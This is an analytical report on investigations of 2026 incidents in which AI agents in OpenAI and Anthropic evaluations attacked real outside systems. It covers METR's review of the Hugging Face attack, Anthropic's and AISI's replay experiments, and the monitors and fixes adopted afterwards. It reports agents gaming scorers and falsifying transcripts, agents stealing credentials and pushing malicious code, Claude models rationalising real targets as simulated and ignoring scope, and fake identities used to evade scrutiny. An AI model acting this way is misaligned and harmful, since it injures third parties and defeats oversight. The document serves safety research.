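The investigators then tested the larger collection with another 100 random messages. For 93, they found the exact action that produced the message. For six more, they could identify the agent but not the action, usually because part of the transcript was missing, and they could not trace the last one. METR concludes that its transcripts include the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, but only a bit over 90% of the activity itself. The first claim is slightly stronger than the sample supports,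 since 99 successes in 100 are statistically compatible with a true share of about 95%. The test also sampled only messages from the board, so it could not detect an agent that took part in the attack without posting there. METR searched the transcripts for other channels and judged that they carried only a small minority of the communication.

The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so the team also had to reconstruct when each action happened to put events in order. It found moments when an agent saw the time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times of the actions in between. To check the method, the team hid known times and tried to predict them. The median error over about 139,000 cases was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. The estimates are least reliable near the beginning and end of a transcript and wherever an agent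 rarely saw the time.

The investigators also had to check whether the agents had tampered with the evidence. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained a falsified command or result. All the cases the team found were small and obvious tests. METR argues that if agents had progressed to forgeries that left no trace, there should also be forgeries of intermediate skill, and it found none. This argument is reasonable, but the search missed some falsification, and METR accepts that it cannot rule out subtler cases.

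OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see, but METR found false results in the transcripts OpenAI had given it. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different record from those transcripts. Neither organisation explains the discrepancy, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

The message board's contents may also have been altered. By the time OpenAI copied them on 20 July, agents had administrator rights over the system that stored them. METR found attempts by agents to edit or delete messages up to 13 July, but none that succeeded. It had no transcripts from the following week, when tampering would have been easier.

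### AI analysts and their mistakes

Many transcripts were millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) long, so three people could not have read them in six days. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These AI analysts searched all the transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked selected passages themselves.

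The team did not notice some of the AI analysts' errors for a while. One analyst left out a large amount of data when it prepared a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-sounding description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The team asked another AI analyst to look again, and it replied that the first might have overstated the concern, because the other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

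GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the incident, making up about 5% of the agents. METR noticed no case of the model lying in its analysis but was not confident it would have caught one. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" and wrote that the AI analysts were about as capable as the agents they were studying. METR does not mention any analysis by another company's model, which would have been one way to look for a shared bias.

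These weaknesses make it hard to confirm that something rarely happened, because an analyst may have failed to recognise it. Quotations are much easier to confirm, because an investigator can compare them with the transcripts. METR reports that agents often tried to evade automated checks but only rarely seemed intent on deceiving humans. An analyst that reads agents too charitably would tend to report this even if it were false, and an early search for deception missed the falsified commands altogether. OpenAI also found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers, but its review was so large that it presumably relied on AI too.

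In its defence, METR says nobody could have done a comparable investigation in the time available without AI help. It also believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors.

### Answers, or a way past the scorer

The two reports differ on what the agents hoped to find at Hugging Face. OpenAI stresses that they were looking for answers, having inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks. It classes the theft of a solution as a form of reward hacking. According to METR, within hours of finding one another the agents had already worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They were worried about the scorer, the automated program that marks each attempt, because they expected it to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way.

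Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a joint statement by METR and Redwood that the main reason for the attack was "to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it". She also notes that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents. According to METR's summary of the prompt, agents were to use only the specified flaw and would fail if they used another approach. It was therefore reasonable, but wrong, for the agents to expect that flags obtained another way would be rejected. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented any check on how an agent obtained its flag, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

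To measure motives, METR had an AI analyst label the reasons that agents gave in their chains of thought. METR sampled 100 agents that joined the attack on 11 July, during the hour when the most agents joined, and allowed several labels for each. Of these, 97 showed an interest in information about the scorer or access to it, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 in credentials or shared infrastructure more broadly, while 21 wanted to help other agents. When the analyst had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for around 60% and solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30%.

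These figures give METR's interpretation only moderate support. METR had no time to inspect the labels in detail and warns that the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart. For example, an agent that looked for the record of an earlier attempt might have wanted to copy the solution or to learn how the scorer had treated it. A better argument for METR's view is that the agents could already generate correct flags, and many were convinced that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Still, the search for answers may explain how the agents first became interested in Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's chronology, agents asked on 8 July for evaluation material hosted there, three days before hundreds of them joined the attack.

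OpenAI reports that agents tried to fool the automated graders, but it does not present this as the reason for the break-in. The distinction affects what a developer decides to repair. Putting solutions out of reach might deter an agent that is looking for an answer, but it would do little to stop an agent that already has the answer from disguising where it came from.

### Whether the inquiry was too narrow

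Some readers of METR's report welcomed it but thought OpenAI had allowed far too small an investigation. They objected to the seven-day window, the fixed list of questions and the lack of access to the main model, and some thought it unacceptable to analyse the incident with a model that had taken part in it. Others denied that the study was independent at all, because OpenAI controlled access and redactions. This arrangement falls well short of the aviation standard. One critic argued that METR should have withdrawn publicly once it learned that agents had begun to coordinate before the period it could examine.

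METR thinks that outside investigators need more access than it received. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants them to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. It also wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents.

METR says in its report that it accepted less because its work depends on good relations with developers, and it did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. It acknowledges that these concerns influenced its judgement during drafting and redaction, but stands by its conclusions. It also says that OpenAI answered questions openly and shared more data on request, and calls the exercise "an excellent precedent".

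The history of the visits partly supports this. OpenAI extended access from two days to six and supplied far more transcripts than it had at first, and the falsified records came to light as a result. If METR had refused the original terms, it might have learned none of this. But OpenAI never widened the scope to let outsiders examine how training had produced the behaviour, and the next developer to invite them in can cite the same restrictions as a precedent.

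## Replaying the Claude security incidents to test explanations of them

METR's team had to explain the behaviour of the agents in the Hugging Face attack from what the agents had done and written, because it could not run the model behind most of the attack. Anthropic could still run the Claude models that had broken into outside systems during its own tests. In July 2026 it published an explanation based on what those models had written. It then replayed the incidents with details changed, and by September it had withdrawn the explanation.

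### The July explanation

The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July happened in cybersecurity exercises built by an outside company, which the news site Forkast identifies as Irregular. Each exercise gave Claude a fictional scenario, a target machine and a hidden piece of data to retrieve. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. None of the instructions listed the systems in scope.

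Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. One of those systems leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 mistakenly attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one in its exercise. An internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, broke into a third party's system after its assigned target went offline.

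In its first account, Anthropic described these events as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model does not act as its developer intends. Claude had repeatedly written that the internet it could reach was simulated, and Anthropic inferred that Claude attacked real targets because it believed this. That explanation is correct only if Claude held the belief and would have behaved differently without it. Claude's written reasoning is weak evidence that it held the belief and almost no evidence that the belief changed its behavior.

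The account also fit Opus 4.7 poorly from the start, because the model's reasoning described its target as a real website with real users. AISI was more careful when it disclosed its own incident five days later. It wrote that its analysis so far gave "a mixed picture" and that it could not yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

In September Anthropic replaced its July account with one based on two tendencies in the models. The first, which it called biased reasoning, is interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify what the model is doing. The second, recklessness, is a readiness to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic still held that the incidents would not have occurred without the open connection, but it no longer thought a sincere mistake explained the rest of what happened. It attributed the error in the July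 account partly to its wish to disclose quickly.

### How a replay tests an explanation

Anthropic staff read the models' chain of thought, asked the models follow-up questions at chosen points in the transcripts, resampled from edited transcripts, and examined the models' activations.

Reading a model's chain of thought requires no experiment, but the chain of thought leaves out some of what influences the model. Follow-up questions can reveal more, but the answers change with the wording of the questions, and Anthropic worried that the answers were biased.

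Resampling is the most direct test of a causal claim, such as that a model attacked because it believed its target was simulated. In Anthropic's replays, another Claude model makes up the computer's responses, and a grading model checks whether the harmful action occurred. The effect of an edit is the difference between the rates of the harmful action with and without it.

The replays are limited by their imperfect match with the original setting. The restarted model also inherits everything the original run had already done, so it may continue an attack partly because one is under way.

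Anthropic examined activations with natural language autoencoders (NLAs) and the simpler word-scoring tool, which it calls the template lens. A high lens score for a word such as "perhaps" means the network is in a state that often leads to that word. The lens scores only single words. NLAs produce whole paragraphs, but these sometimes contain fabricated details. Anthropic gave most weight to cases where both tools indicated the same concept.

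The investigators could not check every decision their grading models made. They trust comparisons between conditions more than single percentages, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient will usually be wrong in the same direction in both conditions.

### What Mythos 5 wrote and what it did

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise evidence of the real internet, Anthropic showed each result the model had received during the incident, on its own, to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident itself, Mythos 5 had clearly interpreted results as real only three times, or in about 1% of its actions. It described them as part of a simulation 72% of the time and did not address the question in the other 27%.

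The gap somewhat overstates the bias. The copies had to answer a question that the original run could ignore. They also had not read the instruction that there was no internet access, and that instruction gave Mythos 5 a legitimate reason to expect a simulation.

However, that instruction was present throughout, so it cannot explain how the model's answers changed over time. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 decided to publish the malicious package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By action 250 this had fallen to about 15%, and it was near zero when the model published the package at around action 1,400, even though most of the new evidence pointed towards a real internet.

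Late in the run, just after a compaction, the share of such answers jumped back to about 40%. In a compaction, the software running the agent replaces a long transcript with a summary to save space. A summary contains no new evidence about the internet, so the answers must have depended partly on the text that had built up before the compaction.

Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm somewhat more often when the question was presented as a private note that no operator would read (27% of answers, compared with 13% ordinarily). When it admitted some chance of harm, investigators asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called that figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 2% or less.

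Anthropic argues that when two of the model's answers contradict each other, at least one cannot be an honest report of what it believes. This assumes the model had a settled belief. It may instead have worked out a new answer each time, in which case neither is much evidence of what drove the attack.

The replays avoid this difficulty because they measure actions. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from two points, one where it was still exploring and one where it was about to commit to publishing the package, and edited the latest results to make the internet look more obviously real or more obviously fake. At the later point, signs of a real internet raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model went ahead in about 45% of replays whichever version it saw. In one replay, it wrote that it might have found the real index "or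 a very complete simulation" and continued.

This result is the strongest evidence against the July explanation. If the attacks had depended on the model's belief that it was in a simulation, such a large rise in expressed doubt should have prevented at least some of them.

One edit did stop Mythos 5 from publishing the package by its original route. The investigators added a line stating outright that the machine was on the live public internet and was not a replica. The model never published by that route in these replays, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do so. Together with the other replays, this is consistent with a model that proceeds as long as it can find any room for doubt that the target is real. Mythos 5 may also have treated such a blunt line as a warning to stop, and responded to the warning more than to the fact. Under either explanation, the model was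 not simply mistaken about where it was, since it kept going after acknowledging that the target might be real.

Anthropic also inserted a reminder from the user that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 never stopped without a reminder, but it stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder came at the end of the transcript. This fell to 55% when one turn of the model's own activity followed the reminder, 45% with two turns and 40% with three.

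Anthropic attributes the decline to momentum, meaning that a model continues on a course because it is already on it. Investigators saw the same pattern in the other two incidents. But an older instruction may carry less weight whatever the model has done since. Filling the gap with unrelated text would help distinguish these explanations, but Anthropic reports no such test.

### Doubts that appear only in the activations

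If Mythos 5 privately doubted that it was in a simulation, its activations might show it, and Anthropic found slight signs of such doubt. In sentences that described the environment as simulated, the template lens detected words of uncertainty such as "probably" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text. The NLA results look more striking. Of the 234 actions where Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated, 44 (19%) had an NLA paragraph containing a signal that the environment was real. Anthropic left out cases where the surrounding text already used the word "real" or questioned the simulation, since the NLA's paragraph could have reflected that text.

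The 44 cases may not be moments when the model knew the truth and wrote something else, because "real" has other uses. In one example, the NLA produced text about a real payment page having loaded, which may mean only that the page worked. Anthropic compared the template lens scores with matched text but gives no such comparison for the 44 cases. If an NLA also produces text describing things as real for 19% of passages about simulated systems, the same rate here is not evidence that the model knew the truth.

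Some NLA descriptions also sound like admissions of guilt. Anthropic examined 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its surroundings simulated. In 103 of them (4%), at least three of five NLA readings described the model as rationalising, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that this phrase may simply describe the text accurately, since the model was arguing that its situation was simulated and would probably have continued with the task afterwards.

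Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive alongside the rest of the evidence, which seems right. The replays already show that the stated belief did not control the model's actions, without any claim about what the model privately knew.

### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Opus 4.7's behaviour needs a different explanation, because it did not claim that its target was fake. When Anthropic questioned it at points throughout the attack, it agreed in 89% of answers that the company was real. It answered 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the system, and was unsure the rest of the time. It usually argued that the company must be part of the exercise because it was reachable from the exercise network and had the right name.

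In replays of the unedited transcript, Opus 4.7 went on to interact with the company's systems about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record that showed a business several years old barely changed the rate (67%). A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read pages or data. A firmer note from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

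The Mythos 5 result is stronger evidence than the Opus 4.7 result that whether a target is real doesn't affect the model's actions. The cues changed what Mythos 5 wrote but had no effect on what it did. Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real, so the record gave it no new information, and Anthropic expected no effect. Its replay does little more than confirm that the model had not been relying on the belief that it was in a simulation.

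Anthropic concludes that the attack appeared to depend on the model's belief that it was authorised. The banner and the note are evidence that the model responds to a prohibition, but weaker evidence that it already had a view about whether it had permission, because a model that had never considered permission would probably also obey a clear prohibition. Opus 4.7 raised the question of ownership or permission in only 1.5% of replays. The attack may have happened less because the model wrongly believed it had permission than because it never considered the question.

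### The research model that happened to stop

The internal research model appeared to behave best in the original transcript. After its target went offline, it used about 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that this internet was a complete replica. It broke into a neighbouring system, but much later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

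Anthropic restarted the model from the moment of recognition and let it take up to ten more actions. The model backed off in only 5.5% of replays. Its restraint in the original run was therefore largely luck, which nobody could have discovered by reading that run alone.

The company's name did matter, since the model never backed off when the investigators replaced the name with a fictitious one. They also wrote the opening of the model's reasoning themselves. The model stopped in 100% of replays when the opening called the situation real, in 14% when it was neutral, and in none when it called the internet simulated. But writing a conclusion into a model's reasoning is a much stronger intervention than showing it evidence, so the 100% figure does not measure how often the model would reach that conclusion by itself.

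It is hard to estimate how much longer the attack might have lasted, because Anthropic does not know how closely the model's decisions are linked. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping every ten actions, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and a 90% chance within 400. If its decisions are closely linked, a model that fails to stop once may keep failing.

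The model's reading of the evidence was biased, though less than Mythos 5's. Separate copies of the model judged 66% of its observations to be signs that the internet was real, while the model itself had read 31% that way during its long deliberation. Some of the evidence was ambiguous, such as implausibly fast replies. But in replays of the deliberation, the model concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time, so its mistake was not due to chance.

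When investigators suggested to the model that it had been explaining away inconvenient results, it at least partly agreed in every answer. The question was leading, and a model that tends to agree with its questioner would also agree. But the question does not always produce agreement, since Mythos 5 admitted bias in only about 23% of answers about its own transcript.

The NLA evidence is weak here as well. In 225 of 300 answers, the research model indicated that it would not proceed against a real target, but in 210 of those it then continued, usually by arguing that the target was simulated. Ten of those 210 answers showed a stable signal of rationalising. Anthropic found no such signal in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. This is the right comparison, but at most 15 answers to this question fit that description, and even if the signal were equally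 common among them, there would be about a 50% chance of finding none.

Anthropic also changed the task by telling the model that it could end the exercise without penalty if the environment had failed and it could justify stopping. In every replay from the point where its target went offline, the model now gave up within four turns. The lack of a permitted way to stop was therefore probably part of the cause.

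The fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, supports the same conclusion. The model had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abort the task eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it from doing so. It then broke into a third party's machine. It never described the environment as simulated in its reasoning, although in 87% of its reasoning passages it treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise.

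### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic then looked in its models' training for the origin of the biased reasoning. It used graders to search for episodes in which a model recognised a rule and argued its way around it, for example by deciding that a shortcut was technically allowed. These made up 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% near the end. Behaviour that training rewards should usually become more common, so Anthropic infers that its training tasks were not directly encouraging this. The inference covers only mild forms of the reasoning, because nothing in training was nearly as severe as the incident, and Anthropic says it is unclear how closely the mild and severe forms are related.

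A more specific lead was the model's excuse that "this isn't real". In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and justified it by saying that the website or program was a mock-up. These episodes clustered in some tasks that involved using a computer's graphical interface, and flaws in some of those tasks made the intended solution unavailable. The model was right that it was using mock-ups in training. Since many training tasks are simulations, Anthropic suggests that its models may tend to assume they are in one whenever they are uncertain. This would explain why Mythos 5 erred towards believing it was in a simulation during the incident, without assuming a motive, but not why it became more certain of this as the attack went on.

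Anthropic also had reason to reconsider its decision to leave some tasks out of Mythos 5's training. These tasks were impossible for a legitimate reason, and they rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic had trained one version of the model with them and another without them. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released that one.

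To measure the effect of such tasks, Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 saved midway through training and trained it with a wider set of them. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), the average score for biased reasoning was about 5.2 at the midpoint, 4.1 in the released model and 2.8 in the new copy. Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake and thinks it probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

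This is good evidence that more training of this kind reduces the problem. It is weaker evidence about the effect of Anthropic's decision to drop a set of tasks, because the new copy was trained on a broader set. Another difference is that the released version's training penalised unnecessary clarifying questions, which might make a model less inclined to check whether a target is in scope. Anthropic found no single root cause and cannot say why the fault was so severe in Mythos 5.

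### The October studies

On 23 October AISI and Anthropic each published a study of the incident at AISI, in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. The internet connection was deliberate in this case. During the run, Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas". Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that when someone challenged the model, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. This looks like awareness of wrongdoing, but a model that thought it was playing against simulated defenders might do the same.

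*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* summarises AISI's work, and the full report by Järviniemi and colleagues describes the experiments. The researchers took the summary that a compaction produced just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, removed words that misleadingly described real people as simulated, and added up to 16 clarifications. Some stated, for example, that the project's maintainer had a long-standing account, had no link to the exercise, and was out of scope. The researchers ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification. In each replay, the model resumed work from the edited summary for up to 50 turns in a simulated setting.

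When asked, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person once it had been given about four clarifications. But even with 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 replays, counting preparation as continuing. The researchers then added a section that explicitly told the model not to attack. It still continued the attack in three of 25 replays, which is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 31%.

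The position of the information may explain why this result differs from Anthropic's finding that one blunt line stopped Mythos 5 from publishing its package. Anthropic put its line in the most recent result the model had seen, while AISI put its clarifications in a summary of past work that still listed the attack among the model's next steps. AISI's replays also began later in the attack, after the model's first attempt on the maintainer. Both differences are consistent with how the scope reminder lost its effect within a few turns.

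Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the gap between answers and actions may exist because alignment training carries over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they did not test this. A simpler possibility is that the question itself makes the model consider harm. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the replays with an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A model may therefore answer an investigator correctly because of a consideration that played no part in the attack. The size of the gap also depended on the wording of the question. Six of seven models attacked in circumstances where they said it would harm real people, but only three showed a clear gap when asked whether the maintainer was real.

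Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the arguments Mythos 5 gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and listed 15 kinds that they considered plainly invalid. The most common, in 90% of answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, as many human programmers' projects do. In about a third of its answers, the model argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the maintainer blocking its progress must be part of the exercise. Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was fake, which allowed the attack to continue. The researchers take this as evidence of motivated reasoning.

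The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it seems. The maintainer was real, so sound arguments existed for that conclusion, and a model arguing the opposite had to rely on bad ones. A general tendency to suspect simulations would produce the same pattern. A sharper test would use a case in which the model really is in a simulation but admitting it would make the task harder.

A further experiment offers better support. Järviniemi and colleagues questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of the 25 replays that had all 16 clarifications. As the attack went on, the model said more often that the maintainer was simulated and gave more invalid arguments. In 18 of the 25 replays, another model, Opus 5, judged that the new evidence counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise. It judged that the evidence favoured a link in only one replay. A fixed suspicion of simulations would not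 grow stronger as contrary evidence came in.

In its August report, AISI had suggested simpler contributing causes, including errors in some of the task instructions that made the exercise seem impossible to solve legitimately. But AISI noted that in some runs the agent did the same when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. An apparently impossible task may make the behaviour more likely, as it seems to have done at OpenAI, but the behaviour also occurred without one.

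Anthropic examined the main transcript in depth and reviewed the eight other runs in which Mythos 5 had gone beyond the exercise. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the fake accounts "a severe form of dishonesty", which is very different from the operational failure of July. The two October studies only partly support each other, because the teams shared transcripts and discussed their findings while they worked.

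### When the model is right about the simulation

Replays of these incidents have a weakness that is hard to remove. The explanation being tested is about a model that wrongly said its surroundings were simulated, but in a replay they are simulated, and the model may notice.

Anthropic ran into the problem when it built new exercises resembling the incidents. In every run where Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, it treated at least part of the situation as fake in its reasoning. In 76% of these runs it appeared to think the whole environment was simulated, and in the others it accepted that the infrastructure was real but thought the people were bots or actors. Since the model was right, these runs cannot show whether it would reason its way to the same conclusion despite good evidence that the situation was real. This is less of a problem with edited replays of the original transcripts,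 because most of what the model reads in them is a record of real events.

AISI left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of its main replay results because the model so often recognised the simulation. The problem was smaller for Mythos 5, which in only 9% of the incident replays considered whether the responses to its commands were simulated.

The opposite error can also occur, when a model behaves well because it suspects its alignment is being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two October studies differ on whether newer Claude models attacked less because of better training or because of awareness of being tested.

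A replay also starts from one transcript, so it can show what made a difference at that point in that run but not how common the behaviour is. To study this, Järviniemi and colleagues ran models through 100 other simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs, and when it did not try, it mostly cited practical obstacles. These were hacking exercises with the usual safeguards switched off, and nobody knows how often the model would do this in ordinary use.

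Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count harmful behaviour as evidence against a model even when the model writes that it is in a simulation. They cite OpenAI's finding that 0.76% of its internal traffic, which was real work, showed signs that the model thought it was in a simulation.

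## What reviews changed, and who checks them

Reviews are meant to prevent the next failure, so much of their value depends on the repairs that follow. Developers announced dozens of repairs in 2025 and 2026 but published measurements for only a few. Most of those measurements come from simulations or from replays of incidents the developer already understood.

The longest lists of repairs are in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary that accompanied its technical report, and in Anthropic's 31 August post on security and alignment.

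| Action | Examples | Did the developer measure the effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | OpenAI restored an earlier GPT-4o; Anthropic reversed faulty changes to Claude's servers and to Claude Code; xAI deleted instructions from Grok | Partly: xAI replayed the conversations that had gone wrong but published no figures |
| Training change | Anthropic tried more tasks that reward accepting failure; OpenAI is adding rewards for stopping safely | Anthropic did, in simulation; OpenAI gives no results |
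| New pre-release test | Anthropic added three scenarios based on the summer's incidents; OpenAI built a test of attacks on infrastructure | Both ran the tests, but that does not show whether they predict new failures |
| Monitoring | Anthropic built a classifier that blocks escape attempts; OpenAI extended its monitoring of reasoning to training and evaluations | Yes, on records of past incidents |
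| Restricted access | AISI stopped enabling internet access as standard; Anthropic and OpenAI isolated their test environments | Barely: Anthropic searched recent runs for escapes |
| Response process | OpenAI set a 30-minute limit for deciding whether to pause; Anthropic wrote rules for outside testers | No |

### Better scores in simulation

Anthropic rebuilt parts of the summer's incidents as a simulated hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Across 150 runs, Anthropic counted how often each model did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package or deceiving a person. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

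The improvement looks smaller next to the older models. In the same exercise, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 21%, Opus 4.7 22% and Sonnet 4.6 27%. Mythos 5 was an outlier, and its successors have mostly returned to the level of the models before it. Only Sonnet 5, at 12%, did clearly better. All of these rates are probably higher than a fixed exercise would give, because the AI that runs the simulation tries to draw out bad behaviour.

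Anthropic found two reasons for the drop. The newer models concluded less often that they were in a simulation, and even when they did, they were less likely to do something severe. The second reason is more reassuring, because a model that behaves well while taking a simulation for reality has made a mistake, though a safe one.

The best evidence for any single repair is Anthropic's training experiment. A copy of Mythos 5 trained on a wider set of alignment tasks averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 later averaged about 1.7 and 1.6. Anthropic suspects the extra tasks explain some of that improvement, but it had also been removing flawed tasks from training and has not separated the two effects. Progress was not steady, since the earlier Mythos Preview had already averaged about 2.4.

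OpenAI's most striking figure is that attacks on infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold with the system prompt and software that customers already had, without any new repair. OpenAI had not used this setup in the evaluation that went wrong. In its technical report, it attributes the reduction to the ChatGPT setup in one passage and the Codex setup in another. It calls the experiments preliminary and does not give the number of runs, which matters because a reduction this large takes many runs to establish. If models attacked in half of the runs without this setup, a 100-fold reduction would bring the rate to 0.5%, and it would take about 600 runs without an attack to be 95% confident that the rate was below that.

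OpenAI has not yet published results from its planned training changes. It wants to reward models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping. It is also building exercises that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions. OpenAI reproduces an exchange from July that shows why these are needed. An agent had paused because it doubted that it should run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation.

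One criticism of OpenAI's July 2026 account of incidents with long-running models was that it never traced the failure to the company's own written rules for model behaviour. This matters because the fix depends on how the rules failed. If they did not cover the situation, the developer needs to rewrite them, but if they covered it clearly and training rewarded the opposite, the developer needs to change the rewards. OpenAI's August summary of the Hugging Face incident discusses reward hacking, persistence on impossible tasks and the influence of other agents, but not whether the written rules covered such a case.

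### Why a test built from one incident may miss the next

Before July, Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. It now runs such a test before each release. The test is worth having because known failures come back. A sycophancy test, for example, would have given OpenAI a good chance of catching GPT-4o's flattery before launch. Failures that nobody has seen are harder to predict.

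Anthropic's own results show how poorly a score on one test carries over to a similar one. Besides the hacking exercise, Anthropic gave its models ordinary programming tasks that they could not complete without probing or breaking out of the test environment. Mythos 5.1 never tried to break out, although it had done something severely harmful in a third of the hacking runs. Sonnet 4.6 had one of the lower scores in the hacking exercise but tried to break out in 70% of the programming runs, more than any other model. (Anthropic's text gives Mythos 5 that distinction, but its chart puts Mythos 5 at 59%.)

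Results from replaying the real transcripts differed just as sharply. Opus 5 held back every time Anthropic restarted it at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to publishing its malicious package. It almost never held back when restarted in the internal research model's transcript, at the point where that model was turning to its target's neighbours. A test based on only one of these incidents would have given a misleading picture of Opus 5.

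Anthropic also built a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. None of its eight production models carried out the attack, including Mythos 5, which had attacked real outsiders in two other tests. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack carried it out in 38% of runs, so a model can fail the test. But Anthropic had no access to the OpenAI model behind the real attack and cannot know whether that model would fail, so the production models' results are weak evidence that they are safe.

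Some of this mismatch is hard to avoid. Designers build tests around the features of an incident that seem important afterwards, and they may choose the wrong ones. Once a test exists, developers also train and select models with it in mind, so scores can improve faster than behaviour elsewhere. More capable models may also recognise the test. Anthropic is adding impossible tasks, groups of agents and runs of thousands of turns, which widens the range of its tests, but mostly to cover the kinds of failure seen in the summer of 2026. OpenAI concedes that "future incidents may not resemble this one" and says it is looking for more general methods.

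### Catching the behaviour and deciding to stop

Since tests will miss some failures, both companies have also invested in catching them as they happen. Anthropic built a classifier to detect when a model probes its test environment aggressively, tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic says the classifier reliably catches the behaviour seen in the incidents, but gives no detection rate.

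An older safeguard, Claude Code's "auto mode", reviews an agent's actions before they run. Anthropic reports that it would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic suggests the last rate was low because the research model's attack looked too much like a normal hacking exercise, which the reviewer's instructions allowed. A different monitor, which relied on the model's stated reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

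OpenAI had no system monitoring its models' reasoning during the July evaluations. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so they ought to do well on that incident. It does not say how often the system raises false alarms, which will affect how seriously staff take real ones.

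Outsiders have also given the monitors a harder test by trying to defeat them. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found a number of new vulnerabilities, according to a 22 October summary in METR's *Updates*. In a similar exercise in March, a METR employee had found several vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring and security systems.

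In June, OpenAI's on-call staff let a flagged run continue. Under the new procedure, the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the responders cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, which sensibly puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds. It gives no figures on how quickly staff have responded so far.

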